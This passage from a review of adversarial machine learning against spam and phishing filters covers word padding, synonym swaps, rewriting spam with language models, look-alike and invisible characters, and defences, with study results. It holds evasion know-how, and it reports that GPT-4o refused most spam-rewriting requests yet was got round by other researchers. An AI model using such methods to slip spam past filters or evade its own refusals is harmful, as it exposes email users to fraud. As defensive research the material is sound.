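| Split-projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Split-subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |
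| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Split-half depends on where the sender puts the good words. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered them through the message instead of appending them, split-half caught only 50.6% of the spam, so it missed almost every padded message. Split-term is unaffected by the position of the words. It also reduces performance on unaltered mail far less than removing ham words does, and it requires no training on attacked messages.

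However, Jorgensen and colleagues considered every filter defeated for practical purposes in a test where the attacker knew the training data and the features, and padded all of the spam. Split-term caught 74.3% of the spam, and 77.2% of what it blocked was spam. The other splitting methods caught less than half. A version of split-term that kept only the spam-like part was immune to good words but caught at most 75.7% of the spam. This is close to the 74.3% that full split-term caught under attack, which suggests that split-term gets much of its extra accuracy from detecting that a message lacks ham words, which an attacker who knows the right words can add.

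### Expecting the attack

A naive Bayes filter can also take the attack into account when it calculates probabilities, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues proposed in 2004. Gallego Alcalá describes their method in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021). The filter first learns from unaltered mail. For each spam message, the method then calculates which changes would get it past this filter with the least effort. Finally, the filter recalculates how likely each incoming message is to be spam, assuming that spammers make these changes.

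The last step replaces the probability of the received message x′ among spam with a sum over all the original messages x that it could have come from:

P(x′ | spam) = Σ P(sender changes x into x′) · P(x | spam)

The probability among ham stays the same, because honest senders don't disguise their mail. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows everything about the other, so the chance of each change is either 0 or 1. In *Adversarial classification* (2018), Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues replaced that assumption with uncertainty, using an approach called adversarial risk analysis. Their program draws many possible spammers at random, with different gains, costs, risk tolerances and beliefs about the filter. It works out the best attack for each one and uses the share who would change x into x′ as the probability of that change.

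In the toy filter, adding "meeting" to "refinance free" cut the odds of spam from 60 to 3. Suppose we now build into the filter the assumption that a fifth of the spammers who would send "refinance free" without "meeting" add that word. Under this assumption, "meeting" appears in about 21% of spam containing "refinance free", nearly the same share as in ham, so adding it leaves the odds near 60. Spammers have no reason to add "meeting" to a message without any spam words, so there it still counts as evidence of ham. Unlike the non-negative constraint, this defence makes the filter more expressive, because a word's effect now depends on the rest of the message.

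Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on Spambase, a public set of 4,601 messages described by 54 chosen words, with an attacker who could add one word. Accuracy stayed above 90% under attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports 91.9% accuracy in the same kind of test, with 1.9% of ham blocked and 17.7% of spam missed. Gallego Alcalá reports that, on the same data, the accuracy of ordinary naive Bayes fell from 89.1% to 77.4% under attack.

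The attacker-aware filter did better on attacked mail than ordinary naive Bayes did on unaltered mail, mainly because it blocked less ham. Naveiro and colleagues explain that their simulated spammer almost always adds a word, so a message that looks like unpadded spam is probably ham. The filter could therefore fail against a spammer who doesn't bother to add anything. If the toy filter were built on the assumption that 99% of spammers pad "refinance free", the odds that the bare message is spam would fall from 60 to 0.6, and it would pass. Naveiro and colleagues also tested attackers whose beliefs about the filter differed from the assumed ones. Accuracy stayed above 87%, but those attackers were still choosing the attack they believed was best.

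Computing time is another obstacle. If a message contains 100 words from the filter's vocabulary, it has 100 possible originals with one word fewer, 4,950 with two fewer and 161,700 with three fewer, and the program has to simulate attackers for each. Naveiro and colleagues reduce the work by sampling the possible originals. Gallego Alcalá moves the work into training, where the model learns from equal amounts of clean and attacked mail, with attacks that allow for uncertainty about the filter's weights. A logistic regression and a small neural network trained this way reached 94.6% and 96.0% accuracy on attacked Spambase messages, higher than the ordinary versions reached on clean ones. Both models used a vocabulary of 54 words, far smaller than a working mail filter's.

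### Are sparse filters less secure?

A sparse model gives most features a weight of zero. Demontis and colleagues concluded that there is an "implicit trade-off" between security and sparsity. An attacker has to change only a few features to defeat a sparse model, so a secure model needs to use many, some of them redundant. Fleshman and colleagues replied that the trade-off isn't absolute, because their non-negative filters are sparse but adding words can't defeat them.

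The two groups assumed different attackers. K changes can lower a linear score by at most the combined size of the K largest weights that the attacker can exploit. An attacker who can only add words exploits negative weights, so a filter without any is safe from this attacker, however few positive weights it has. An attacker who can also remove words can exploit positive weights too, which makes a filter with a few large positive weights fragile, as Demontis and colleagues argued.

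Sparsity alone doesn't protect a filter even against added words. The ordinary filters that failed after seven and four added words were also trained with a penalty that favours sparse models, but that penalty left some good words with large negative weights. The constrained filters did better because they gave zero weight to exactly the words an attacker would need to add. Fleshman and colleagues tested them only against additions to spam, so their experiment doesn't show how well the filters withstand removals.

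### Removing the spam words

The non-negative constraint does not protect against changes to a message's own spam words, which a sender can still delete, disguise or replace. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, by Li and Vorobeychik, studies such replacements. Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that the constraint is still useful because rewriting a message takes more effort than pasting in a list of words. Globerson and Roweis had worked on the opposite problem, training a classifier to withstand the loss of its most informative features. Biggio and colleagues give deliberately misspelled spam words as an example of such a loss.

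In the toy filter, the constraint makes it easier to get spam through by removing words. If the sender replaces "refinance" with "restructure", the message becomes "restructure free". The original filter scores it 0.41 and blocks it, because its threshold is 0. The constrained filter scores it 1.10, below its threshold of 2, and lets it through. Lowering the threshold to 1 would stop it, but the filter would then block every message that contains "free", including a tenth of all ham.

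## Why word-count filters miss reworded spam

In 2003, spammers trying to get past Bayesian filters mostly padded their messages or disguised suspicious words. Of the tricks Graham reviewed that year, he thought only rewriting the message in less spammy language was likely to succeed. He still expected filters to win, because rewriting takes a lot of work. Spam software could insert random words or misspell the incriminating ones, but it couldn't reword a sales pitch. "It would take AI to do that," he wrote. Spammers would have to write more cleverly themselves, and he doubted that many of them could.

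Graham was also optimistic because some offers may be impossible to reword. His own filter assigned a spam probability of 0.9612 to "refinance", 0.9862 to "lenders" and 0.9995 to "mortgage", and it is hard to advertise a mortgage without these words. A euphemism stops working once filters have learned it, so each mortgage spammer would need expressions that no earlier one had used. Filters that look at several words at a time would learn replacement phrases too. Finally, Graham suspected that the people who answer spam wouldn't respond to a calmer version.

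### Separate weights for words with the same meaning

A rewrite affects a word-count filter only through the words that disappear and the words that replace them. If the filter ignores absent words, then

change in log-odds = Σ weights of the new words − Σ weights of the removed words

In the toy filter, replacing "refinance" with "restructure" changes the score by −0.69 − 3.00 = −3.69, and replacing "free" with "complimentary" changes it by 0.00 − 1.10 = −1.10. Together, these changes lower the score from 4.10 to −0.69. The odds of spam are 60 to 1 for "refinance free" and 0.5 to 1 for "restructure complimentary", so the filter lets the reworded version through even though it makes the same offer.

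The filter gives each word its own feature and count and doesn't connect synonyms, so the 20% of spam messages that contain "refinance" have no effect on the weight of "restructure". More training data from the same kind of mail wouldn't help much, because the weight of −0.69 correctly reflects that "restructure" is more common in ham than in spam in unaltered mail. The weight becomes misleading only when spammers start using "restructure" in place of "refinance".

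Rewriting also defeats non-negative weights and splitting a message into parts, since there may be no spam words left for them to protect.

A more complex classifier doesn't solve the problem either if it uses the same features. A decision tree or neural network that receives only word counts can combine the unchanged words in more ways, but the counts still contain nothing that links "refinance" to "restructure". Bigrams can make the problem worse at first, because replacing one word in the middle of a sentence removes two familiar pairs and creates two that the filter may never have seen.

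### Automatic synonym replacement

In 2007, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, automated the simplest kind of rewriting, replacing single words. A spammer who does this has to guess which words raise the score in other people's filters. Karlberger and colleagues argued that these filters have similar weights because everyone gets much the same spam. In three spam archives from 2006, they found that on average about 80% of one month's 100 most frequent tokens were also in another month's top 100, and about 94% were in its top 200. This suggests that suspicious words are easy to predict. It is weaker evidence that the replacements' weights are predictable, because those also depend on the legitimate mail each user receives.

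Their program looked up every word of a message in a SpamAssassin filter they had trained on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 ham messages. If a word's spam probability was above a set limit, the program searched WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, for a synonym or a more general term with a lower probability. Language-processing tools first worked out the word's part of speech and likely sense, so that "car" would become "automobile" and not "cabin".

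They took 100 spam messages from May 2007, removed every header except the subject line, and corrected any words the spammers had disguised. They then ran the program on the messages and sent the results through SpamAssassin, DSPAM (another open-source filter) and Gmail.

| Version of the 100 messages | Missed by SpamAssassin | Missed by DSPAM | Missed by Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No words replaced | 25 | 25 | 15 |
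| Words above 80% replaced, lowest-scoring synonym | 30 | 46 | 22 |
| Words above 60% replaced, lowest-scoring synonym | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Words above 60% replaced, random synonym | 32 | 54 | 21 |

DSPAM, which relies heavily on its Bayesian classifier, missed more than twice as many messages in the third version as in the original. Of the 75 messages it had originally caught, a net 28 (37%) got through, compared with 8% for SpamAssassin and 9% for Gmail. The program had chosen its replacements using SpamAssassin's weights, so the DSPAM result also shows that a spammer can succeed without knowing the target's own weights.

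SpamAssassin did better because its Bayesian classifier is only one of many tests that add or subtract points from a message's total. SpamAssassin blocked messages at 5 points. The Bayesian classifier contributed between −2.6 and 3.5 points, but a single link to a site on a blocklist could contribute more than 10, so a message with such a link would have over 7 points even with the lowest Bayesian score. Rewording badly affected the classifier itself. In the most aggressive version, which also disguised some words that had no suitable synonym, the share of messages with the highest Bayesian score fell from 30% to 2%, and the share with the lowest rose from 10% to 25%. Rewording alone doesn't get around the blocklists, but Karlberger and colleagues point out that spammers could do so by changing their links often.

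Picking synonyms at random worked about as well as picking the ones with the lowest spam probability. A spammer can therefore vary the wording from message to message, which should slow down a filter that learns from blocked mail. But there were few synonyms to choose from. At the 60% limit, the program tried to replace 36 words per message and found an average of 1.92 synonyms for each, with none for 23% of them. A word-count filter learns one word at a time, so it needs enough examples of each replacement word, not every version of a message. Graham's point that euphemisms stop working over time therefore still applies.

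The program also made mistakes, such as replacing "link" with "nexus" and "go" with "locomote". In a diet advertisement, it changed "weight loss results" to "weight passing results". Brand names such as "Viagra" have no synonyms. Karlberger and colleagues suggested that a person could choose the most natural of several versions, but they didn't test whether readers understood or trusted the altered messages. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that an automatic check that compares word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent how words are used) doesn't easily detect some kinds of invalid substitution. Success rates for synonym attacks may therefore include messages that no longer work as spam.

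### Synonyms outside the vocabulary

The attacks on linear filters in Lowd and Meek's work measure effort by the number of features that the spammer changes. With a weight aᵢ for how much feature i matters to the spammer, the cost of turning the preferred message x into x′ is

cost = Σ aᵢ · |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

On this measure, replacing "refinance" with "restructure" counts as two changes, since one word disappears and another appears. Li and Vorobeychik argue that this overstates the spammer's difficulty, because the message still serves the same purpose. They call such a replacement feature cross-substitution. Their version of the measure groups words that can stand in for one another and doesn't count swaps within a group, so the spammer can change many more words without adding to the measured difficulty.

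Their main concern is a common step in building filters, keeping only the most informative words. This speeds up training and reduces overfitting, where a model learns accidents of the training data. But it can also discard the synonyms a spammer would switch to.

Suppose the toy table also contained "remortgage", which occurs in 1% of spam and 0.1% of ham. Its ratio would be 10 and its weight 2.30, so the filter would block "remortgage complimentary". Li and Vorobeychik's experiments ranked words by the difference between their frequencies in spam and ham. That difference is only 0.9 percentage points for "remortgage", compared with 19 for "refinance". A filter that kept only the top few words in this ranking would drop both "remortgage" and "complimentary", so the message would score 0 and pass. Dropping a rare word would hardly affect how the filter handles ordinary mail.

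Li and Vorobeychik trained naive Bayes, a linear and a non-linear support vector machine, and a neural network on the Enron mail collection, using between 5 and 1,000 words. They then simulated spammers with limited numbers of queries. Each classifier's error on unaltered mail stopped improving beyond a certain number of words. Under attack, the best number of words tended to be higher, especially when the groups of interchangeable words were larger. The non-linear models had the same problem, which fits the idea that the weakness comes from the features and not from the form of the function. However, the words within each group in the Enron comparison differed by at most two letters, so the experiment is better evidence about misspellings than about synonyms, although the argument covers both.

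Their simpler remedy replaces each group of words with a single feature that records whether any of them is present. In the toy filter, "refinance" and "restructure" would share one feature, and "free" and "complimentary" another. If the words occur independently within each class, about 20.8% of spam and 3.0% of ham contain at least one word from the first group, a ratio of 7. For the second group, the ratio is 2.8. "Refinance free" and "restructure complimentary" now both have odds of about 20 to 1, so the filter blocks both.

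Grouping words makes the filter less expressive because it can no longer give the words in a group different weights, and it blocks some legitimate mail as a result. A manager's note with the words "restructure report" scored −2.30 without the groups but scores about 0.33 with them, so the filter blocks it. Li and Vorobeychik found that on the Enron mail, grouping often did better than two existing methods designed to resist adversaries. It did relatively poorly on a collection from a linguistics mailing list, where even an ordinary support vector machine had a fairly low error. Grouping also requires a list of interchangeable words, and it misses a spammer who replaces a word with a phrase or rewrites the whole sentence.

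Their second remedy trains a linear classifier against simulated spammers. The program looks for weights that give a low error on unaltered ham and on spam as the spammers would alter it in response to those weights. To make this feasible, it groups similar spam messages under about 100 simulated spammers and adds new attacks as it finds them. The resulting classifiers had far lower error than the alternatives in every test. They also used more words as the simulated spammers became stronger, which agrees with Demontis and colleagues' view that a secure classifier can't rely on a few features. But the spammers in the main comparison could make only five or ten queries, while Lowd and Meek's simple attack used thousands.

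### Rewriting by language model

A large language model can rephrase a whole message without needing a synonym for each word. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite spam from SpamAssassin's public collection in a less aggressive style, keeping all the links. They first ran the original messages through SpamAssassin and set aside those it failed to catch. They did this once with the original headers, apart from anonymised addresses and a new date, and once with only a few basic headers. For comparison, they replaced words from a published list of more than 750 spam-like expressions with milder ones.

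| | Most headers removed | Headers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before any change | 1,902 of 2,091 (91.0%) | 904 of 2,361 (38.3%) |
| Passed after word replacement | 0 of 189 | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) |
| Passed after rewriting by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 101 of 137 (73.7%) | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) |

The study's headline result of 73.7% comes from a test in which SpamAssassin, without most of the headers, had already passed 91% of the spam before any rewriting. The 137 rewritten messages come from the remaining 9%. Josten and Weis also report that 95.8% of the initial spam, or 2,003 messages, got through by the end, but 1,902 of those had passed unaltered. They acknowledge that the choice of filter and the age of the collection, almost 20 years, may have affected the results. With the headers in place, rewriting got only 9.4% of the blocked messages through, because it left the evidence in the headers unchanged.

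It is also doubtful that the study tested a Bayesian filter. According to Apache's SpamAssassin help page *Bayes doesn't seem to be working for me!*, the Bayesian component stays off by default until it has learned from 200 ham and 200 spam messages. Josten and Weis used the default configuration and describe no training. If they did none, the component was off when the test began, and SpamAssassin relied on its fixed rules. The packaged version they used also disables DNS lookups by default, so it probably did not use online blocklists, which had helped SpamAssassin in Karlberger and colleagues' test.

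The Bayesian component could have switched on partway through the test. SpamAssassin learns automatically from some of the mail it scans, and Apache warns that it can learn spam as ham if the message triggers none of the spam rules. An all-spam test stream, most of which passed, could have trained the component badly. Josten and Weis don't report whether this happened. Whether or not it did, their figures don't measure how well a properly trained naive Bayes filter withstands rewriting. The failure of word replacement isn't evidence about naive Bayes either, because Karlberger and colleagues' replacements exploited learned weights, and SpamAssassin may have had none.

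The study gives clearer evidence on Graham's objection about labour. Rewriting 1,443 messages cost $2.45, or about 0.17 cents each. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about a fifth of the requests. The newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%, although other researchers got it to do similar work that same year.

It is less certain how much of the original offer survived. Josten and Weis compared embeddings of each message before and after rewriting, using a measure that is 1 for texts with equal meaning and −1 for opposites. The average was about 0.8, and no human readers took part. In an example from a poster on the follow-up research (Josten, 2025, in *Large Language Models as a Cyber Threat*), the original sentence urges readers to call a toll-free number to speed up their website. The rewritten sentence only invites them to make contact for more information, and it sounds less like spam partly because it no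 longer mentions what is for sale.

The poster sets out a plan for measuring such attacks and analysing the changes, but reports no new test results. Josten has since worked on filters that use sentence embeddings, which assign similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. The University of Duisburg-Essen lists his September 2025 talk on using these embeddings to detect paraphrased spam.

### Trained classifiers on rewritten phishing

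Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, ran the test that Josten and Weis's study lacks. They trained naive Bayes, logistic regression and a support vector machine on phishing and legitimate mail, then tested them on other messages from the same sources. The classifiers used word counts, adjusted so that words found in many messages count for less. GPT-4o rewrote the phishing messages in two ways, once from an instruction alone and once with three successful rewrites to imitate.

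The first test set had 600 short phishing messages, most of them about things like blocked accounts and full mailboxes. Naive Bayes missed 33 of the originals, 82 of the messages rewritten from an instruction and 182 of those rewritten with examples. Logistic regression missed 31, 85 and 140, and the support vector machine 45, 67 and 179. The second set had 400 longer messages, mainly offers of large sums of money and requests for personal details. Afane and colleagues also asked five language models to classify each message in this set.

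| Detector | Originals missed, of 400 | Rewritten from instruction, missed | Rewritten with examples, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 12 | 51 | 64 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 65 | 73 |
| Support vector machine | 10 | 57 | 82 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 19 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 28 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10 | 34 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 46 | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 | 76 | 89 |

These are counts of missed phishing messages. Afane and colleagues report recall for legitimate mail rather than phishing, since their counts add up only if legitimate mail is the "positive" class. For example, they give naive Bayes a recall of 75.4% on the hardest version of the first set, but the filter caught 418 of 600 phishing messages, or 69.7%.

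Rewriting weakens trained word-count filters, but they can still catch much of the phishing. Naive Bayes caught 70% of it in the first set and 84% in the second after the more effective rewriting. One likely reason is that a request for a password or a payment still needs some of its usual vocabulary. Afane and colleagues note that words such as "login" remained common in the rewritten messages.

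The three word-count filters have no consistent order of robustness to reworded spam. When GPT-4o had examples to imitate, its rewrites did the least damage to logistic regression in the first set and to naive Bayes in the second. The training difference that made logistic regression much weaker against well-chosen good words has no clear effect here.

The language models' performance also fell. Llama 3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet missed 50% to 60% as many of the hardest messages as naive Bayes, and they blocked less legitimate mail (6 to 8 messages out of 400, compared with 25 for naive Bayes). GPT-3.5 missed about as many of the hardest messages as naive Bayes, and Gemini 1.5 missed more. The common claim that expressive models handle rewording better therefore holds for three of these five models. Newer models have since replaced all five.

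Part of the drop in detection came from changes to the content. Afane and colleagues had GPT-4o remove deadlines, threats and sums of money and add a personal greeting. A fraud message that no longer mentions a large sum has lost some of its meaning as well as its wording, so any detector, however expressive, has less evidence to use. The test therefore overstates the effect of rewording alone.

Afane and colleagues also tried Word2Vec, which can relate synonyms because it assigns similar lists of numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. On average, it was 5.4% less accurate than the adjusted word counts, but they don't give separate figures for rewritten mail.

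Retraining worked better. After Afane and colleagues added machine-rewritten phishing to the training data, the three classifiers' accuracy on such messages rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, to 94.4% for the support vector machine. That test contained only phishing, so it doesn't show how much more legitimate mail the retrained filters would block. The training and test messages were also rewritten in similar ways, and a spammer can ask a language model for a different style. Graham expected each euphemism to work only until filters learned it, but spammers can now generate a new one for a fraction of a cent.

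A filter can also measure style instead of vocabulary. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) describes a detector that uses 60 features, such as the number of imperative verbs and the density of clauses. With these features, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, reached 96% accuracy. Swapping synonyms would leave most of the features unchanged, but a full paraphrase could alter them. The study also used only 63 machine-written phishing messages.

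### How much spam is machine-written

Spammers now use language models on a large scale. The email security company Barracuda, working with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, estimated that language models had generated at least 51% of the spam in their dataset as of April 2025 (reported in Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*). The figure was at least 14% for business email compromise, in which the sender typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money.

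Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a program wrote a given message, so the researchers used three detection methods and calibrated them on mail sent before ChatGPT launched, when people wrote almost all of it. The 51% is a conservative estimate from the most precise method. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of machine-generated phishing, cites a higher industry figure of 82.6%, but that figure is for phishing messages with any signs of AI use.

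Spammers may use language models for reasons other than evading filters. The Barracuda study found that attackers used them to polish messages and to produce several versions of the same one. Polishing removes spelling and grammar mistakes that might put off a reader, while multiple versions could also help against filters that learn from blocked mail. In industry figures cited by Chen and colleagues, phishing campaigns that used AI had click-through rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional ones. This casts doubt on Graham's hope that reworded spam would stop attracting replies, although the campaigns may have differed in more than their wording.

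The dataset contained only malicious messages that Barracuda had detected, so it can't show how many machine-written messages got through. It does show that a commercial system, which can use more than a message's words, still catches a lot of machine-written spam. Asaf Cidon of Columbia, one of the researchers, told Shein that the trend was nothing to worry about as long as such spam remains text-based.

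## Misspellings, look-alike characters and the choice of tokens

Disguising a word, unlike rewording a message, leaves most of its letters in place. How many of those letters a filter can still use depends on how it splits text into tokens, a choice separate from the model's size.

### One disguised word in three vocabularies

If a sender writes "refinnance" instead of "refinance", a word-level filter won't find it in its vocabulary. The toy filter ignores unknown words, so "refinnance free" loses the 3.00 that "refinance" contributed and scores 1.10. The filter still blocks it, but if the sender also misspells "free", the score drops to 0 and the message passes. Other word-level filters replace all unknown words with a shared "unknown" token, which can have its own weight. If misspellings are more common in spam than in ham, that weight is positive and the sender gains less from misspelling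 words.

A subword tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary of common words and word pieces, and it splits any other word into pieces from that vocabulary. The tokeniser of BERT, a pretrained neural network from Google, has about 30,000 entries. "Refinance" might be a single token, while "refinnance" might become "ref", "inn" and "ance". No letters are lost, but the network has to infer the word's meaning from three unrelated fragments instead of one familiar token.

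A character model receives text one letter at a time. The misspelling "refinnance" adds only one letter to "refinance", so the model still receives nearly all the evidence. But it has to learn which strings are the same word, and it is not guaranteed to treat these two alike.

Look-alike letters, or homoglyphs, are a more extreme case. A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" look the same, but computers store them as different characters. Swapping one for the other gives a word-level filter an unknown word and gives the other two filters a letter from a foreign alphabet. Invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, can also break up a word without changing how it looks.

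### More variants to try

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that a character model was the easiest to fool, even though it loses the least information. They trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then let an attacker change one or two letters in each review. The attacker could add a letter, drop one, swap two adjacent letters or replace a letter with one from an adjacent key, but could not change the first or last letter of any word. It tried every permitted change until one changed the classification.

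| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, no attack | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

The first three classifiers use the same type of network, so the differences between them come mainly from the input. BERT also differs in size and pretraining. It was the most accurate on unaltered reviews, but a one-letter change lowered its accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for the word-level network. The changes rarely confused people. In a sample of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier, 48 kept their original sentiment.

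A classifier's robustness to misspellings depends on how many different inputs an attacker can produce. Suppose the attacker may add, drop or replace one letter of "refinance", or swap two neighbouring letters, without changing the first or last letter. This allows 201 additions, 7 deletions, 175 replacements and 6 swaps, for a total of 389 misspellings. None of them is an ordinary English word, so a word-level filter treats them all as the same unknown word, and the attacker gains nothing by trying more than one. A character model receives 389 different inputs, and the attacker needs only one that it misclassifies. Subword tokenisers also turn different misspellings into different sequences of pieces.

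This advantage matters most to an attacker who can test variants. A sender who picks one misspelling blindly can't exploit the other 388.

### Measuring sensitivity

Pruthi and colleagues turned this count into a measure that they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = average of (number of different inputs the classifier receives / number of variants the attacker tries)

For the misspellings of "refinance", it is 1/389, or about 0.3%, with a word-level vocabulary, and 100% with a character model.

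Their defence lowers sensitivity by putting a word recogniser in front of the classifier. This small network reads the first letter of each word, the last letter and the letters in between without their order, and predicts the intended word with the help of the surrounding text. If it doesn't recognise a word, it can pass it on unchanged, ask a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with the neutral word "a". The three options had these results against a mixture of all the letter changes:

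| Treatment of unrecognised words | Words the recogniser got wrong | Sensitivity with character or subword input | BERT's accuracy, one letter changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Ask second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

The most accurate recogniser didn't give the best protection. Replacing unrecognised words with "a" leaves the attacker with fewer options, but it also discards information, which can lower accuracy on unaltered text. In a second task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, this replacement cut BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%, partly because it altered correctly spelled names.

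Adversarial training did little in these tests. Training BERT on attacked reviews raised its accuracy with one letter changed only from 45.8%, with no defence, to 47.0%. Pruthi and colleagues observed that the retrained models didn't cope with attacks on words that hadn't been attacked in the training data.

### One code for many spellings

A word recogniser still makes mistakes, and an attacker can search for them. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a fixed table that assigns a code to every word, and similar words can share a code. The classifier receives only the codes, so if every permitted misspelling of a message produces the same codes, none of them can change the classification, whatever the classifier's size.

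The table has to balance stability, which means giving a word and its misspellings the same code, against fidelity, which means giving different words different codes. Dropping one letter turns "free" into "fee", so perfect stability requires a single code for both, and the filter can no longer distinguish a free offer from one with a fee. Giving each word its own code preserves such distinctions but leaves many misspellings with the code of some other word.

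Jones and colleagues scored each possible grouping of words as

Φ = γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability

Here stability is minus the average number of different codes assigned to a word's possible misspellings, with common words counting for more. Fidelity falls when several common words share a code. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. The program starts with 100,000 words in separate groups and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger raises Φ the most, until no merger raises it.

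They tested the result on six language tasks, none of them spam filtering, against an attacker who could make one change to every word. Even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions. The codes usually reduce these to a handful of different inputs, so a program can check them all. On average, BERT with the codes classified 71.3% of examples correctly in every permitted version. A search that tried only a tiny fraction of the versions lowered ordinary BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 6.6%, and that of BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser from 78.2% to 35.3%.

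The method lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 10.1 percentage points, to 76.1%. As with Li and Vorobeychik's groups of interchangeable words, the filter gives up distinctions to remove an attacker's options. The guarantee covers only the permitted changes, which don't include look-alike letters or spaces inside words.

### Learned similarity and text cleaning

Google's RETVec takes a less strict approach. It is a vectoriser, the component that turns words into numbers for a neural network, and it has no vocabulary (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It writes each of a word's first 16 characters as 24 binary digits, and a small network with 230,000 parameters compresses these into 256 numbers. The network was trained on words from 157 languages, with up to four random typos in each word. Training made the numbers more similar for versions of the same word and less similar for different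 words, so a misspelling should get numbers close to those of the original.

RETVec gives each misspelling slightly different numbers instead of merging variants into one code. An attacker can look for a version that changes the classification, so there is no guarantee like the one for shared codes. But RETVec didn't lose accuracy on unaltered text, where it averaged 88.0% over four datasets and three types of network, compared with 84.4% and 85.8% for two common subword tokenisers. Bursztein and colleagues also report up to 15% more resilience when a fifth of the words contain typos.

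Google (2023) replaced the vectoriser in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec and reported a 38% higher spam detection rate, 19.4% fewer false positives and 83% less use of its specialised processors. The better input allowed a smaller model to do at least as well, which is evidence that the input matters independently of model size. However, Google gave no absolute rates. If the old classifier caught more than about 72% of all spam, a 38% increase in that share would exceed 100%, so the figure may refer only to spam that other defences had missed. The figure also doesn't show how much of the gain came from disguised words.

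Another option is to clean the text and keep a conventional classifier. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) removed numbers and special characters, as is usual, but also corrected spelling and split run-together words. They then trained logistic regression and four other classifiers on averaged Word2Vec embeddings of the cleaned emails.

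DeepWordBug, a standard attack, got 423 phishing emails past logistic regression without spelling correction and word splitting. When these emails went through the usual preprocessing again, the classifier caught only 16% of them. With the two extra cleaning steps, 431 emails got through at first, but the classifier caught 94% of them after cleaning. Against TextBugger, an attack that changes a larger share of the words, the five classifiers caught 39% to 78% of the emails that initially got through with the extra cleaning, and 17% to 42% without it.

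These results show that the corrector undoes misspellings that weren't chosen to defeat it. Kulal and colleagues cleaned the emails after the attack had finished, so the attacker never searched for misspellings that the corrector would turn into the wrong word. In Jones and colleagues' test, the attacker searched with the recogniser in place, and BERT's accuracy fell to 35.3%. Cleaning also lowered the best F1 score on later mail without attacks, from 86.6% to 84.4%.

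### Disguised text messages in 2026

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested disguises on filters that people use. Their collection contains 67,010 text messages from 2012 to 2024, 39% of them spam. They set aside 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages for testing and sent messages to three phone apps from a new SIM card, so the apps couldn't rely on the sender's reputation. They also tested three online services, built for general text or email, and 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

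| Filter, without attack | Spam missed | Ham blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mezo (app) | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 23.7% | 13.0% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Plino (online service) | 16.6% | 65.0% |
| OOPSpam (online service) | 68.8% | 0.5% |
| SpamHunter (online service) | 85.4% | 7.9% |
| Most accurate open-weight model | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The other open-weight models missed between 10% and 73% of the spam. Salman and colleagues then trained seven classifiers on the remaining messages. A small BERT with 28.8 million parameters did best, missing 1.1% of the spam and blocking 0.3% of the legitimate messages. It also caught 910 of 913 scam messages from a separate collection published in 2024. Training on recent, relevant messages therefore made a large difference on spam that had not been altered to evade detection.

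Disguised text helps a spammer only if it arrives intact. Salman and colleagues sent ten messages with each type of disguise to an Android phone and an iPhone, both as ordinary SMS and over RCS, its internet-based successor. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived and displayed correctly. A third trick, which uses control characters to reverse the displayed order of the text, failed because the sending app corrupted it. The test used one SIM card in one country, so other networks may treat these characters differently.

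The visible disguises changed at most one character in each of the 500 most common spam keywords and did not alter links, addresses or phone numbers. The table shows the share of spam that each filter missed. The researchers trained the classifiers in the last five rows themselves.

| Filter | No disguise | Space inside words | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 10.4% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
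| SMS Shield | 21.5% | 48.6% | 54.8% | 57.3% |
| VeroSMS | 20.7% | 45.2% | 53.7% | 59.6% |
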